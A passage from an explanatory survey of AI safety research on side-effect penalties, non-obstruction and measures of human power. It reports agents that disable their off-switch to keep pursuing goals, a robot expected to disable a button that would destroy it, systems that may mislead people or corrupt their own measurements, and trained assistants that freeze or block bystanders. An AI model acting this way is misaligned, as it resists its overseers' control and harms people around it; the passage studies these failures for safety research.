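| Disabling its off-switch | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The last column shows why the formula penalises gains as well as losses. If an agent is about to be shut down, doing nothing will leave it unable to pursue any goal. Disabling the switch raises its ability to pursue nearly all of them, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply. The full penalty for disabling the switch is large, so the formula restrains the agent's own power as well as the damage it does.

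This works only if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps to disable its off-switch. If rewards lose 0.4% of their value for each step of delay, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Waiting is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250. A version of the method that made only this one-step comparison failed the test. The full version compares doing nothing throughout with acting and then doing nothing for several steps.

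The method still protects people only as far as their abilities rise and fall with the agent's. Turner has also become less hopeful about using it on very capable systems. On AXRP, Turner compared the severity setting to a knob that limits how much impact an AI may have, and expected competing firms to keep turning it up. Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down, without manipulating them, and Turner said the method provides this only in part. The method may make an agent accept shutdown, but it discourages manipulation only where manipulation is a way to gain power.

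*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding lasting changes and doing the task. It uses a version of the attainable utility preservation penalty for the fourth. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on the objectives above it, so the penalty no longer has to protect people by itself.

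### Non-obstruction

In 2020 Turner proposed a test that looks at people's abilities directly. It asks whether switching an agent on leaves a person no worse able to achieve any goal in a chosen set:

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in the set

V_P(on) is the payoff a person can expect if the agent is on and she pursues goal P in her own way. V_P(off) is the same quantity with the agent off. The agent is non-obstructive for a set of goals if V_P(on) is at least as high as V_P(off) for every goal in the set. Because the calculation uses a goal-conditioned human policy, it measures what she would achieve with her own skills rather than what a perfect planner would achieve.

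Turner illustrates the test with a small game. A person decides whether to switch on an AI. If she leaves it off, she can choose donuts or dogs. If she switches it on, the AI chooses pancakes, donuts or dogs. Suppose she values her favourite at 1 and the others at 0:

| What happens | She wants pancakes | She wants donuts | She wants dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI off, she chooses | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AI on, always pancakes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
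| AI on, always donuts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI on, always dogs | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AI on, tosses a coin between donuts and dogs | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AI on, she chooses from all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An AI that acts without regard to her goal can't pass, because it would have to produce donuts with certainty to avoid obstructing the donut lover and dogs with certainty to avoid obstructing the dog lover. Only the last row is at least as good as the first in every column, and it requires changing the game to give her a further move once the AI is on. Her choices depend on her goal, so by leaving them to her, the AI can avoid obstructing many goals without working out which one she has.

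The test depends on an AI's effects, not its intentions. An AI that perfectly enforced the values people held when they switched it on would obstruct most other goals they might later adopt. Manipulation also counts as obstruction, as when an adviser steers someone to blue shoes whatever shoes she wanted. But the test doesn't limit the AI's power itself. An AI that controlled every kitchen in the world would pass as long as it served whatever people ordered, whereas attainable utility preservation would still penalise it for acquiring the kitchens. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt later studied how non-obstruction relates to shutdown.

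Turner meant non-obstruction as a way to think about what makes an agent safe, not as a training objective. To train an agent on it, a designer would need to estimate what people could achieve for every goal in the set, with and without the agent.

### Be Considerate

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put other people's prospects into the reward itself. Their agent does its task first, and others use the same space afterwards. While it works, it earns α₁ × r₁, where r₁ is its ordinary reward. On the step that brings it to its final state s, it earns

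α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s)

Each value function V gives the reward that someone else could expect to collect from state s onwards if they act as they usually do. P(V) is the probability that V is the right one, so it can cover uncertainty about both who comes next and what they want. The "caring coefficients" are α₁, the weight the agent gives to itself, and α₂, the weight it gives to others. γ discounts the future.

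The sum can be replaced by the worst case, or by an average that counts losses but ignores gains over the starting state. These can favour different actions. Suppose a robot has finished cooking, and either Ann or Ben, with equal probability, will use the kitchen next:

| What the robot does | Ann can expect | Ben can expect | Average | Worst case | Average, ignoring gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
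| Leaves the kitchen as it found it | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | **4** |
| Rearranges it for Ann | 10 | 1 | **5.5** | 1 | 3.5 |
| Rearranges it for both | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | **4** | 3.5 |

In the last column, Ann's score can't count for more than 6 or Ben's for more than 2, so the robot gets no credit for improvements and leaves the kitchen alone. Alamdari and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for others. When the agent used the average, it left the doll near most of the others. When it used the worst case, it reduced the distance for whoever was furthest away. When gains didn't count, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for one of the others.

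A designer can also give each person a separate weight or have the agent consider only whoever would be worst off. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) also suggests giving larger weights to people who can expect less, or having each group choose a shared value function by vote.

Expected reward is still closer to welfare than to freedom of choice. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) offers a formula that measures abilities instead, by adding up the probabilities of the tasks that others could still start. If four tasks are equally likely and three of them need a key, an agent that takes the key away cuts the score from 1 to 0.25. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) takes a similar approach for systems that work out a complete plan in advance, defining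 harmful side effects by how they affect other agents' ability to act.

### What the considerate agents did

The main experiments took place in a grid world where agents collect wood and a hammer and use a key to enter a factory and make a box. There is only one key. In one version two agents worked at the same time, and the first received a share α₂ of the second one's reward. Every step cost 1, so scores closer to zero are better:

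| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With almost no weight on the other agent, the first agent left with the key, and the second couldn't finish. The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and the second gains 90, so any weight above 1/90 makes returning it worthwhile. A designer can therefore prevent a large loss without getting the weight exactly right. With a weight above 1, the first agent waited while the other used the key. It gave up 8 so that the other could gain 8, which left their combined total unchanged.

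Caring too much about one person can also harm others. In another simulation, three agents wanted to reach an exit, and the shortest path ran through a garden whose owner lost 20 if anyone walked on it. The acting agent walked through the garden when it gave the owner no weight, and went around when it gave the owner a weight of 1. With a weight of 10, the owner's loss counted as 200, so the agent gave up 50 to build a fence that kept a third agent out of the garden. The third agent then had to take the longer route.

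The 2022 version of *Be Considerate* tested whether it matters whose abilities the agent measures. Robots prepared food in a shared kitchen before another cook arrived. A robot that ignored the future left the fridge open and ruined the remaining ingredients. When the robot and the next cook had the same abilities, the robot closed the door if it considered either the cook's prospects or its own prospects at the cook's task. When their abilities differed, the robot sometimes did more harm if it considered only its own prospects. For example, in the 2024 paper, a trace of peanut may ruin the kitchen for a student with a severe allergy without reducing what the robot could do there. Attainable utility preservation can miss the same kind of harm because it also measures only the agent's own abilities.

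These agents received the value functions they needed, and in most of the kitchen tests they were told exactly which one applied. Alamdari and colleagues don't address how to obtain realistic ones. They also note that different people's rewards may be on different scales, so giving each person a weight of 1 may not treat them equally. And because the agent's reward reflects its effects only when it finishes, it may have a reason never to finish. They prove that this won't happen if every step carries a penalty, future rewards count in full and the agent is always able to finish, since the total penalty for an endless delay would then exceed that for any bad ending.

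### Compared with what?

The simplest baseline for a penalty is the starting state, but the world changes on its own. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state is out of reach. An agent penalised for this has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, which would stop the customer from using up an option that was theirs. The agent in the earlier table blocked the pallet for the same reason.

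Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves that problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. It can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties. On AXRP, Filan gave a grimmer version, in which an AI cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

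Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the drawback. An agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent may receive a penalty for this when it opens the door. Once the door is open, though, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close it. Turner observed that closing it could even bring a second penalty, because saving the vase is also a change.

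In a revised version of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues had adopted Turner and colleagues' moment-by-moment comparison, but after the door example they recommended comparing with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. With that baseline, the vase on the belt need not be a problem if the penalty counts only losses and ignores how long a state takes to reach. An agent holding an intact vase can still break it, so it hasn't lost anything. But penalising only losses can bring back another fault by letting the agent disable its off-switch. Filan suggested treating the wind differently from people's decisions, or a step towards a goal differently from the goal itself. Turner thought both ideas might help in practice but expected each to have awkward exceptions.

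It can also be unclear what doing nothing means. Turner pointed out that in some environments every move closes off options and no neutral action exists. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes a related proposal by Kosoy, in which the reference is an agent that always hands the decision to a human. That suits an agent that can't simply stop, but a human must be available to decide.

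### When people are badly off without the agent

Non-obstruction compares leaving the agent on with leaving it off, so it is easy to satisfy when leaving it off would be a disaster. Suppose a hostile AI will soon destroy everyone unless this one is switched on. V_P(off) is then close to zero for nearly every goal, so even an AI that kills everyone itself passes the test. Turner proposes imagining what people could achieve by their own efforts within a limited period, such as a month or a year, and leaving such disasters out. This gives a sensible verdict, but the baseline is no longer what would really happen if the agent were off, and someone has to decide which events to leave out.

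Dependence creates a similar problem even without a disaster. Suppose a town closes its kitchens because an AI cooks for everyone. If the AI were switched off, nobody could get donuts or dogs any more, so an AI that serves only pancakes now passes a comparison with its absence. This comparison protects people less as they rely on the agent more. A designer could instead compare with the time before the agent arrived, but that is a starting-state baseline, which would count every later change in people's lives against the agent.

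The test can also be too strict, because it allows no loss on any goal. Suppose a person isn't sure whether she wants P or Q, and her current plan would achieve 100% of what is possible for Q and 40% for P. An AI could tell her about a plan that achieves 99% for Q and 90% for P. She would be glad to know, but telling her lowers what she can expect for Q, so the test forbids it. The AI could tell her if the rule instead required it to preserve 98% of what she could otherwise achieve for each goal. But small losses can add up if the baseline moves with each one, and twenty losses of 2% in a row would leave about 67% of the original.

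### Choosing the goals and modelling the person

No agent can keep every goal achievable, because every irreversible action rules out some goal, and switching on any AI rules out the goal that nobody ever does so. A designer therefore has to leave out some goals, and may choose to leave out others, such as torture. The remaining goals need to describe the world at a useful level of detail. Filan asked whether random goals might concern the positions of individual molecules. Turner replied that auxiliary goals should be of the same type as the agent's real task, which usually concerns objects and other recognisable features. The designer therefore needs to know what kinds of things people might care about, even without knowing what they want.

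How the proposals combine goals also matters. Non-obstruction protects each goal in the set separately, so a rare goal gets the same protection as a common one. Averaging across goals lets the agent take away something that matters to a few people if it gives enough to the rest. With the worst-case formula, one very pessimistic value function can determine everything the agent does.

Attainable utility preservation needs no model of the person, but measuring people's abilities directly requires one, and errors in either direction are dangerous. If the model overrates her, the agent may leave her with options that only a perfect planner could use, as in the corridor with countless doors, and the measure will show no loss. If the model underrates what she could do alone, V_P(off) is too low, and the agent can, without penalty, take away abilities she really had.

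### Penalties and rewards

A reward for raising people's options gives an agent a reason to act even when it has no other task. Krakovna and colleagues showed how this can go wrong with an agent that earned a reward for keeping future tasks possible. In the sushi restaurant, that reward favours taking the food before the customer can eat it. Their remedy was to cap the reward at what doing nothing would have achieved. If nothing in the environment is random, the value of a future task becomes

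min(V_agent, V_baseline)

where V_agent is how well the agent could do the task from its current state, and V_baseline is how well it could have done it after doing nothing. The agent gains nothing by exceeding the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in such environments no policy earns more of this extra reward than doing nothing does.

The cap removes a reason to interfere and to gather resources on people's behalf, but it also removes the reason to help. If a person is trapped behind heavy blocks, as in the grid experiment by Du and colleagues, a robot that only has to avoid making her worse off can leave her there, while a robot that earns reward for her options has a reason to move the blocks. The uncapped version of *Be Considerate* also gives the robot a reason to help, and in one of the kitchen tests the robot left the next cook better off than if it had never been there.

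A penalised agent still has a task to do, and if the reward for that task is large enough, the agent will accept the penalty and take people's options away. If the penalty is too large, the agent may stop working altogether. In the 2019 grids, reaching the goal ended the episode and with it the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty for finishing was the full λ. The reward for finishing was 1, so the agent never finished when λ was above 1. Designers have to set the penalty between these extremes, and the experiments offer little guidance on how to do that outside simulated worlds. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that, for agents built on language models, researchers have mostly looked for unwanted effects when evaluating a system and not when training it.

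## How can a person's power be measured by the goals they can reach?

An agent rewarded for widening people's options, or penalised for narrowing them, has to measure what a person can do. Heitzig and Potham calculate this from the person's chances of reaching each goal she might have, and call the result her individual power. Like empowerment, it is measured in bits, but it accounts for people's goals, mistakes and beliefs, which channel capacity leaves out.

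The switchboard and miswired button examples in the first section showed the problem with measuring power without considering a person's goals and beliefs. A person's mistakes don't affect channel capacity, because it measures the influence of the best possible mix of actions, whether or not a real person could manage it.

### From single goals to individual power

A goal, as before, is a condition on the world, and C(s, g) is the person's discounted chance of reaching goal g from state s:

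C(s, g) = 1 if g already holds in s

C(s, g) = 0 if s is a final state and g doesn't hold in it

C(s, g) = γ × (average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′) otherwise

In this average, she acts as someone with goal g would, mistakes included, while the robot follows its own policy and other people act on any of the goals they might have. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so goals that take longer to reach count for less. If γ is 0.99, a goal she is sure to reach in ten steps has a value of about 0.90, and one she would reach in ten steps half the time has a value of about 0.45.

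Individual power then combines all the goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1 and sets how much reliability matters. Suppose ζ is 2 and there is no discounting. A person who can get either tea or coffee with certainty scores log₂(1² + 1²), which is 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, one that gives her tea or coffee and one that gives her juice or milk, she can reach four drinks, each with a chance of one half. The sum is then 4 × ¼ = 1, so her power is 0 bits. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases, because her choice settles one yes-or-no question about which drink she gets.

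| Situation | Empowerment | Individual power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two reliable buttons | 1 | 1 |
| Two buttons that each fail 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Two coin tosses with four different results | 1 | 0 |
| Two reliable buttons with swapped labels that she trusts | 1 | −∞ |

The last entry is the logarithm of zero. The 2026 paper avoids such values by requiring every state to satisfy at least one possible goal. The person has then always reached at least one goal, so the sum is at least 1 and her power can't fall below 0. An earlier version, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), had no such rule and allowed negative power. The calculations here leave out the goal she has already reached, as do the 2026 paper's examples of menus and confirmations.

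Every possible goal counts equally, however unlikely the person is to have it. This better reflects the power of the owner who approves 99 payments out of 100. Her approvals carry only 0.08 bits of information, but the decision gives her a full bit of power because she can reach either of two goals, "the payment goes through" or "the payment is stopped". If the agent approves everything itself, her power falls to zero.

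Ruiz-Serra and colleagues checked how often the two measures disagree in random environments, rather than ones designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 environments of 50 states each, in which a perfectly rational person made one choice and every outcome was a possible goal. The two measures' rankings of the states had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.58, meaning they put roughly 79% of pairs in the same order. The researchers used ζ = 1, and their set-up favoured agreement because there were no useless switches and the person made no mistakes.

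### What the axioms settle

Part of the formula follows from axioms, and Heitzig and Potham chose the rest. For a single goal, the axioms require the value to be 1 only if the goal already holds and 0 only if the person can't reach it. Otherwise, the value must depend on the values of the possible next states. Many formulas satisfy these axioms. Stricter axioms would have ruled out more of them, but Heitzig and Potham thought such axioms were hard to defend for people who aren't perfectly rational. They picked the simplest formula, a plain average multiplied by γ, and describe this as a pragmatic choice.

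For the combination of goals, the axioms settle much more:

| Requirement | What follows |
|---|---|
| Labels don't matter, every goal counts, goals contribute separately, and unreachable goals add nothing | Power depends on a sum with one term per goal |
| Moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | Each term rises faster than the chance itself |
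| Slowing everything down equally doesn't change which situation ranks higher | Each term is the chance raised to a power ζ greater than 1 |
| The power from two unrelated situations adds up | Power is the logarithm of the sum |

In the 2025 version, the exponent and the logarithm were still design choices, and the paper calls the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary".

The second requirement is the easiest to dispute. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of reaching each of two goals, and the robot can change the chances to 90% and 30%. The change raises the sum of squares from 0.72 to 0.90, so her power goes up, but it halves her chance of success if she has the second goal. The change would therefore violate non-obstruction.

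The axioms don't fix the value of ζ, but there is a symmetry argument for setting it to 2. Someone who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs has log₂ k bits of power. If chance alone decides and every outcome is equally likely, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k. Setting ζ to 2 makes this −log₂ k, the negative of the value for full control. This argument relies on negative power, which the 2026 paper otherwise rules out, so 2 is best seen as a convenient convention.

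### How many options to offer

An agent that maximises empowerment would keep adding options as long as each one led to a new outcome, whereas an agent that maximises individual power would eventually stop, because people make more mistakes when they have more options to choose from.

The prediction relies on a standard model of error, Boltzmann rationality. A person chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how reliably she chooses. If the option she wants has value 1 and the other k − 1 have value 0, she picks the right one with probability

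p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Her power is log₂(k × p^ζ), which is greatest when k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best size is about 19:

| Options on the menu | Chance that she gets what she wants | Her power in bits | Power of an error-free chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 19 | 53% | **2.4** | 4.2 |
| 50 | 29% | 2.1 | 5.6 |
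| 100 | 17% | 1.5 | 6.6 |

Heitzig and Potham conclude that their robot won't overwhelm people. The table supports this less strongly than the claim suggests, because at the "best" size the person fails to get what she wants nearly half the time. The table uses β = 3, but however careful she is, her success rate at the best size is always close to (ζ − 1)/ζ. With ζ = 2, the robot therefore keeps adding options until she succeeds only about half the time. With ζ = 3, it would stop at nine or ten options, and she would succeed about 70% of the time. Most people would presumably rather have ten options and a 69% chance of success than 19 options and a 53% chance, and the two menus differ by less than 0.2 bits.

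The result also depends on how the error rate changes with the number of options. In the Boltzmann model, each extra wrong option makes a mistake more likely. If a person errs at a fixed rate however long the list is, as she might with a well-organised catalogue, her power grows with every option and the limit disappears. The 2026 paper uses a fixed error rate for its next prediction.

### Asking for confirmation

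Suppose a person wants the robot to do either A or B, and each time it asks her which, there is a 10% chance that she names the wrong one. The robot decides in advance how many times to ask. If her answers all agree, it obeys; otherwise, it starts again. Each answer takes one step, and γ is 0.99.

| Times the robot asks back | Chance that it ends up doing what she wants | Discounted chance, 2026 | Discounted chance, 2025 |
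|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 98.8% | **0.964** | 0.984 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 0.958 | **0.988** |
| 3 | 99.98% | 0.941 | 0.980 |

One extra question removes most of the risk. Under the 2026 formula, the delay from a second question outweighs the mistakes it would prevent. The 2025 version left out the time taken by the first round of questions, so it predicted that the robot would ask twice. A robot that maximises channel capacity has no reason to ask, because it makes no allowance for mistakes.

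The number of questions can fall again when the person is very error-prone, because she is then likely to contradict a correct order by accident. The example also assumes that the robot's objective counts only her current power. If it counts her later power too, the robot has another reason to delay, because an irreversible action ends her ability to choose. Heitzig and Potham argue that the robot would still obey eventually, since otherwise she couldn't reach either goal. In the worked example, though, it obeys because it has committed to doing so.

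### Binding commitments

A person can use a robot's help better if she knows how it will respond. The 2025 version illustrates this with a robot that can do A or B and has two buttons. The robot can bind itself to a particular response for each button, simply do A, or let her press a button without knowing what it does. If she makes no mistakes, her power is as follows:

| What the robot does | Her chance if she wants A | Her chance if she wants B | Her power, ζ = 2 |
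|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to a response for each button | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Does A without asking | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Responds to the buttons by a secret plan | ½ | ½ | −1 bit |

The robot therefore commits without having to guess which task she wants. The 2026 paper proves a general version of this result for one perfectly rational person whose goals don't concern the commitment itself. If the robot can bind itself to any complete plan, it can do no better than commit to the plan it would have followed anyway. The commitment doesn't change what the robot does, but it lets the person rely on the robot doing it.

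Explaining a complete plan is rarely possible, so the robot has to make good use of a few buttons. Heitzig and Potham suggest a method like k-means clustering, which sorts items into a fixed number of groups. The robot starts with one random goal per button and works out the best plan for each. It then assigns every possible goal to the button whose plan serves it best, finds a new plan for each group of goals, and repeats these two steps until little changes. The person ends up with a few buttons that together cover as many of her possible goals as they can.

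The second row of the table points to a drawback for people who make mistakes. If she presses the right button with probability p, committing gives her log₂(2p²) bits, which is positive only when p is above about 71%. For someone less reliable, the robot scores higher by ignoring the buttons and doing A. Confirmations can help, since asking someone who is right 70% of the time once more raises her eventual success to about 84%. Where confirmations aren't possible, the preference for reliable outcomes gives the robot a reason to take decisions away from the people who find them hardest. The 2025 version notes that committing is worthwhile only if the person is rational enough and ζ is not too large, but it doesn't discuss who would lose out.

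Taking account of people's beliefs also has a drawback, because the robot may gain by misleading people about one another. Heitzig and Potham expect even a robot that keeps its commitments to disable a button that would destroy it, though usually not one that would pause it.

### Soft maximisation

A robot that always took the highest-scoring action would be drawn to situations where its score is wrong. Heitzig and Potham expect such errors, both because the robot's model will be imperfect and because their formula will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. Their robot therefore maximises softly. It chooses at random, and better actions are more likely:

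P(a) ∝ 2^(β_r × Q(a))

Q(a) is the long-run human power, in bits, that the robot expects after action a, added up across people and time. β_r sets how strongly the robot favours actions with higher Q. With β_r = 5, the robot is 32 times as likely to choose an action whose Q is one bit higher than another's, but only 1.4 times as likely if the difference is a tenth of a bit.

Small errors in the score therefore have little effect on what the robot does, but large ones can still have a great effect. Overestimating an action's score by ten bits makes the robot 2⁵⁰ times as likely to choose it, relative to the other actions. Randomness also causes trouble when there are many poor actions. If one action scores one bit higher than each of 1,000 others, the robot takes it only about 3% of the time.

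Under soft maximisation, the robot also sometimes does things it rates as terrible. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that opens boxes of switches, some of which would destroy the world. With a smaller β_r, the robot stops opening boxes sooner because it allows for its own future mistakes, but it is also more likely to open another box by mistake. They suggest that the robot could plan as if β_r were low, then act with a higher β_r. No experiment in either paper tests whether soft maximisation makes a robot safer.

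Instructing a language model not to maximise may be harder than setting a number in a formula. In an online comment, Heitzig describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 whose written purpose is "to increase (not to maximize!)" human empowerment, yet the agent often tells people that it is trying to maximise empowerment. An agent's statements about its aims are weak evidence of how it acts, but Heitzig doubts that any system that learns how to make decisions can be made verifiably safe enough.

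### The key and the locked door

The 2026 paper contains no experiments, but the 2025 version reports one. It takes place in a small grid where a simulated person can't open the locked door between her and the square she wants to reach. The robot doesn't know which square that is and treats every open square as a possible goal.

In the first phase of training, the program learned how the person would move for each possible goal. In the second, the robot learned by trial and error which actions raised her long-run power, with ζ = 2, both discounts at 0.99 and β_r rising to 5. In all five runs, with different random seeds, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way. Nobody rewarded it for any of these steps. Moving aside is the most telling step, because a robot standing in the doorway would have left her still stuck.

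The experiment shows that a robot can learn from this objective to help a person in a world small enough to store a separate value for every situation. The robot learned reliably across five runs, but all five used the same map. Opening the door also increases the number of squares the person can reach, so an empowerment-maximising robot would have much the same reason to open it. The experiment doesn't include such a robot for comparison, or test the predictions about menus, confirmations and commitments that set this objective apart. During the second phase, the person followed the same policy that the robot used to predict her, so the robot's model of her was guaranteed to be correct.

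### Choosing the list of goals

The robot doesn't need to know which goal a person has, but someone has to decide which goals are possible. The two restaurants from the first section show that this choice can matter a lot. In one, a diner can rule out a dish, and in the other, she gets the dish she names half the time.

| Goals on the list | First restaurant | Second restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a particular dish (4 goals) | −1.2 bits | **0 bits** |
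| Getting a particular dish or avoiding one (8 goals) | **2.2 bits** | 1.9 bits |

Adding the goals of people with allergies reverses the ranking. Neither list is wrong, and the axioms don't favour one over the other.

Heitzig and Potham recognise that a list of goals can distort the result if it splits some goals into many more variants than others. One remedy they consider is to drop the list and make every state a possible goal. But this brings back the switchboard problem, and the robot would again choose the useless switches. In three moves, the person can put the seven switches into 64 settings, which gives her 6 bits. With the switches frozen and the routes open, she can reach four goals or stay where she is, which gives her only 2.3 bits. The 2025 version had rejected single-state goals because they were too specific for complex environments and because the score would change whenever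 a designer described the world in finer detail.

A designer could instead give more weight to more likely goals, and the 2026 paper suggests that a robot could update those weights as it learns about the person. This would combine the method with goal inference and reduce the influence of goals that nobody has, but it would also weaken the protection for rare goals. If "stop the payment" has a weight of 1% and "let it through" has 99%, an agent that approves everything reduces the owner's power by about 0.01 bits instead of a full bit.

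Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising goal-based power can game the choice of goals, for instance if it has any influence over which ones count.

### Relying on a model of the person

Information about real behaviour can correct the robot's model of what a person does, but individual power also depends on what she would do with goals she doesn't have. Small errors in the model can have large effects. The 2025 version suggests that if people typically err between 0.1% and 5% of the time, β should lie between about 3 and 7. With ζ = 2, the best menu size over that range grows from 19 options to about 1,100.

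Suppose the robot assumes that a person's β is 7 when it is really 3. It offers her 1,100 options and estimates her power at 8.1 bits. She finds the option she wants less than 2% of the time, so her actual power is −1.5 bits, compared with 2.4 bits on a menu of 19 options. Soft maximisation would hardly help. The robot estimates that the longer menu is 3.9 bits better, so with β_r = 5 it would be more than half a million times as likely to choose that menu. Underestimating β does less harm. Someone with a β of 7 who gets only 19 options finds the right one 98% of the time, though she loses all the options that the robot left out.

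In the 2025 version, the robot assumes that a person expects the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic. Under this assumption, the robot would underestimate what a person can do when she rightly trusts it. The 2026 paper drops the assumption and takes the model of the person as given.

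Fixing a person's level of rationality, β, may not determine how she acts. Heitzig and Potham describe a person who can keep earning a reward as long as she doesn't leave by mistake. If she expects to stay careful, staying is worth a lot, so she is careful, but if she expects to slip soon, staying is worth less, so she slips more often. Both patterns can fit the same β, and the robot's estimate of her power would depend on which one its calculation found. The 2026 paper avoids the problem by assuming a finite world in which no state recurs.

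Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check that doesn't depend on the model. A designer can record how often people reach the goals they are actually pursuing and compare this with how often they would reach them by chance. The designer must know what people were pursuing, and the check doesn't cover goals that nobody pursued. The researchers recommend it only for monitoring, because a system rewarded for its own measurements has an incentive to corrupt them.

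The same danger applies to the robot's model of the world. If the model wrongly represents a locked door as open, the robot overestimates the person's power and has no reason to fetch the key. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking" and warn that it could come from how the world model is trained, how detailed it is, or which goals are chosen. They call for independent researchers to try to break the whole system, including these parts. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, do not claim that individual power is a safe objective by itself.

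## Whose options count when people's options conflict?

An agent that widens one person's options can narrow someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, raised this problem for care robots. A robot may aim to give the person in its care more autonomy, but relatives and carers share the same rooms, and maximising one person's empowerment may leave the others with less. A fuller paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, calls the person the assistant serves the user and anyone else present a bystander. One of its examples is a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which unintentionally makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet.

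### Measuring a bystander's loss

The paper compares two assistants in the same place with the same people:

D = J(reference) − J(assistant)

J is the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over an episode with later steps discounted. The assistant disempowers her if D is above zero. If she would have 2 bits of empowerment at each of three steps with the reference assistant, but has 2, 1 and 0 with the trained one, she loses 3 bits before discounting. In the experiments, the reference assistant acted at random.

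This comparison can reveal a loss that a measure of reachable places would miss. Suppose an assistant pushes a bystander's wheelchair. The bystander may still get to every room, but if the assistant decides where to go, her actions don't affect which room she ends up in.

The researchers estimated empowerment by simulation. They tried each move a person could make, had everyone otherwise act at random, and recorded where that person ended up after three steps. The estimate therefore covers only the person's own position in the near future and leaves out what the trained assistant would do next.

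### Disempower-Grid

Disempower-Grid is a set of small test worlds. In the main experiment, a user, a bystander and an assistant share a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, and the user starts with little room to move. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to a goal square, score a point for reaching it and then get a new goal elsewhere. One assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and another learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither assistant was rewarded for the bystander's empowerment.

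The researchers tested both on 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
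| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. Since both assistants faced the same layouts, the gap must come from what they learned to do. More ability didn't always bring more harm. The researchers suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user, so it gets in the bystander's way less often. When the goal-inferring assistant could freeze the bystander, it did so repeatedly as she tried to move near the user. The researchers think it did this to remove the noise her movements added. The empowerment estimate already assumes that she moves at random, so the assistant using it has less reason to stop her.

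These percentages count every loss, however small. An assistant equally likely to help or harm the bystander would score about 50%, and only the 96% is far above that. Losses are also measured against a random assistant, which will sometimes freeze the bystander if it can freeze people. This makes a trained assistant look better and may account for part of the 27%.

The largest losses had different causes in different layouts. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, moved boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. It did this when maximising empowerment but not when inferring goals. Another, which could also pull boxes, brought them in from the sides to make a narrow gap and stood in it, though not in every training run. A third, which could move any box, left the bystander shut in the corner where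 she started, because the user's goal never appeared there and freeing her brought no benefit.

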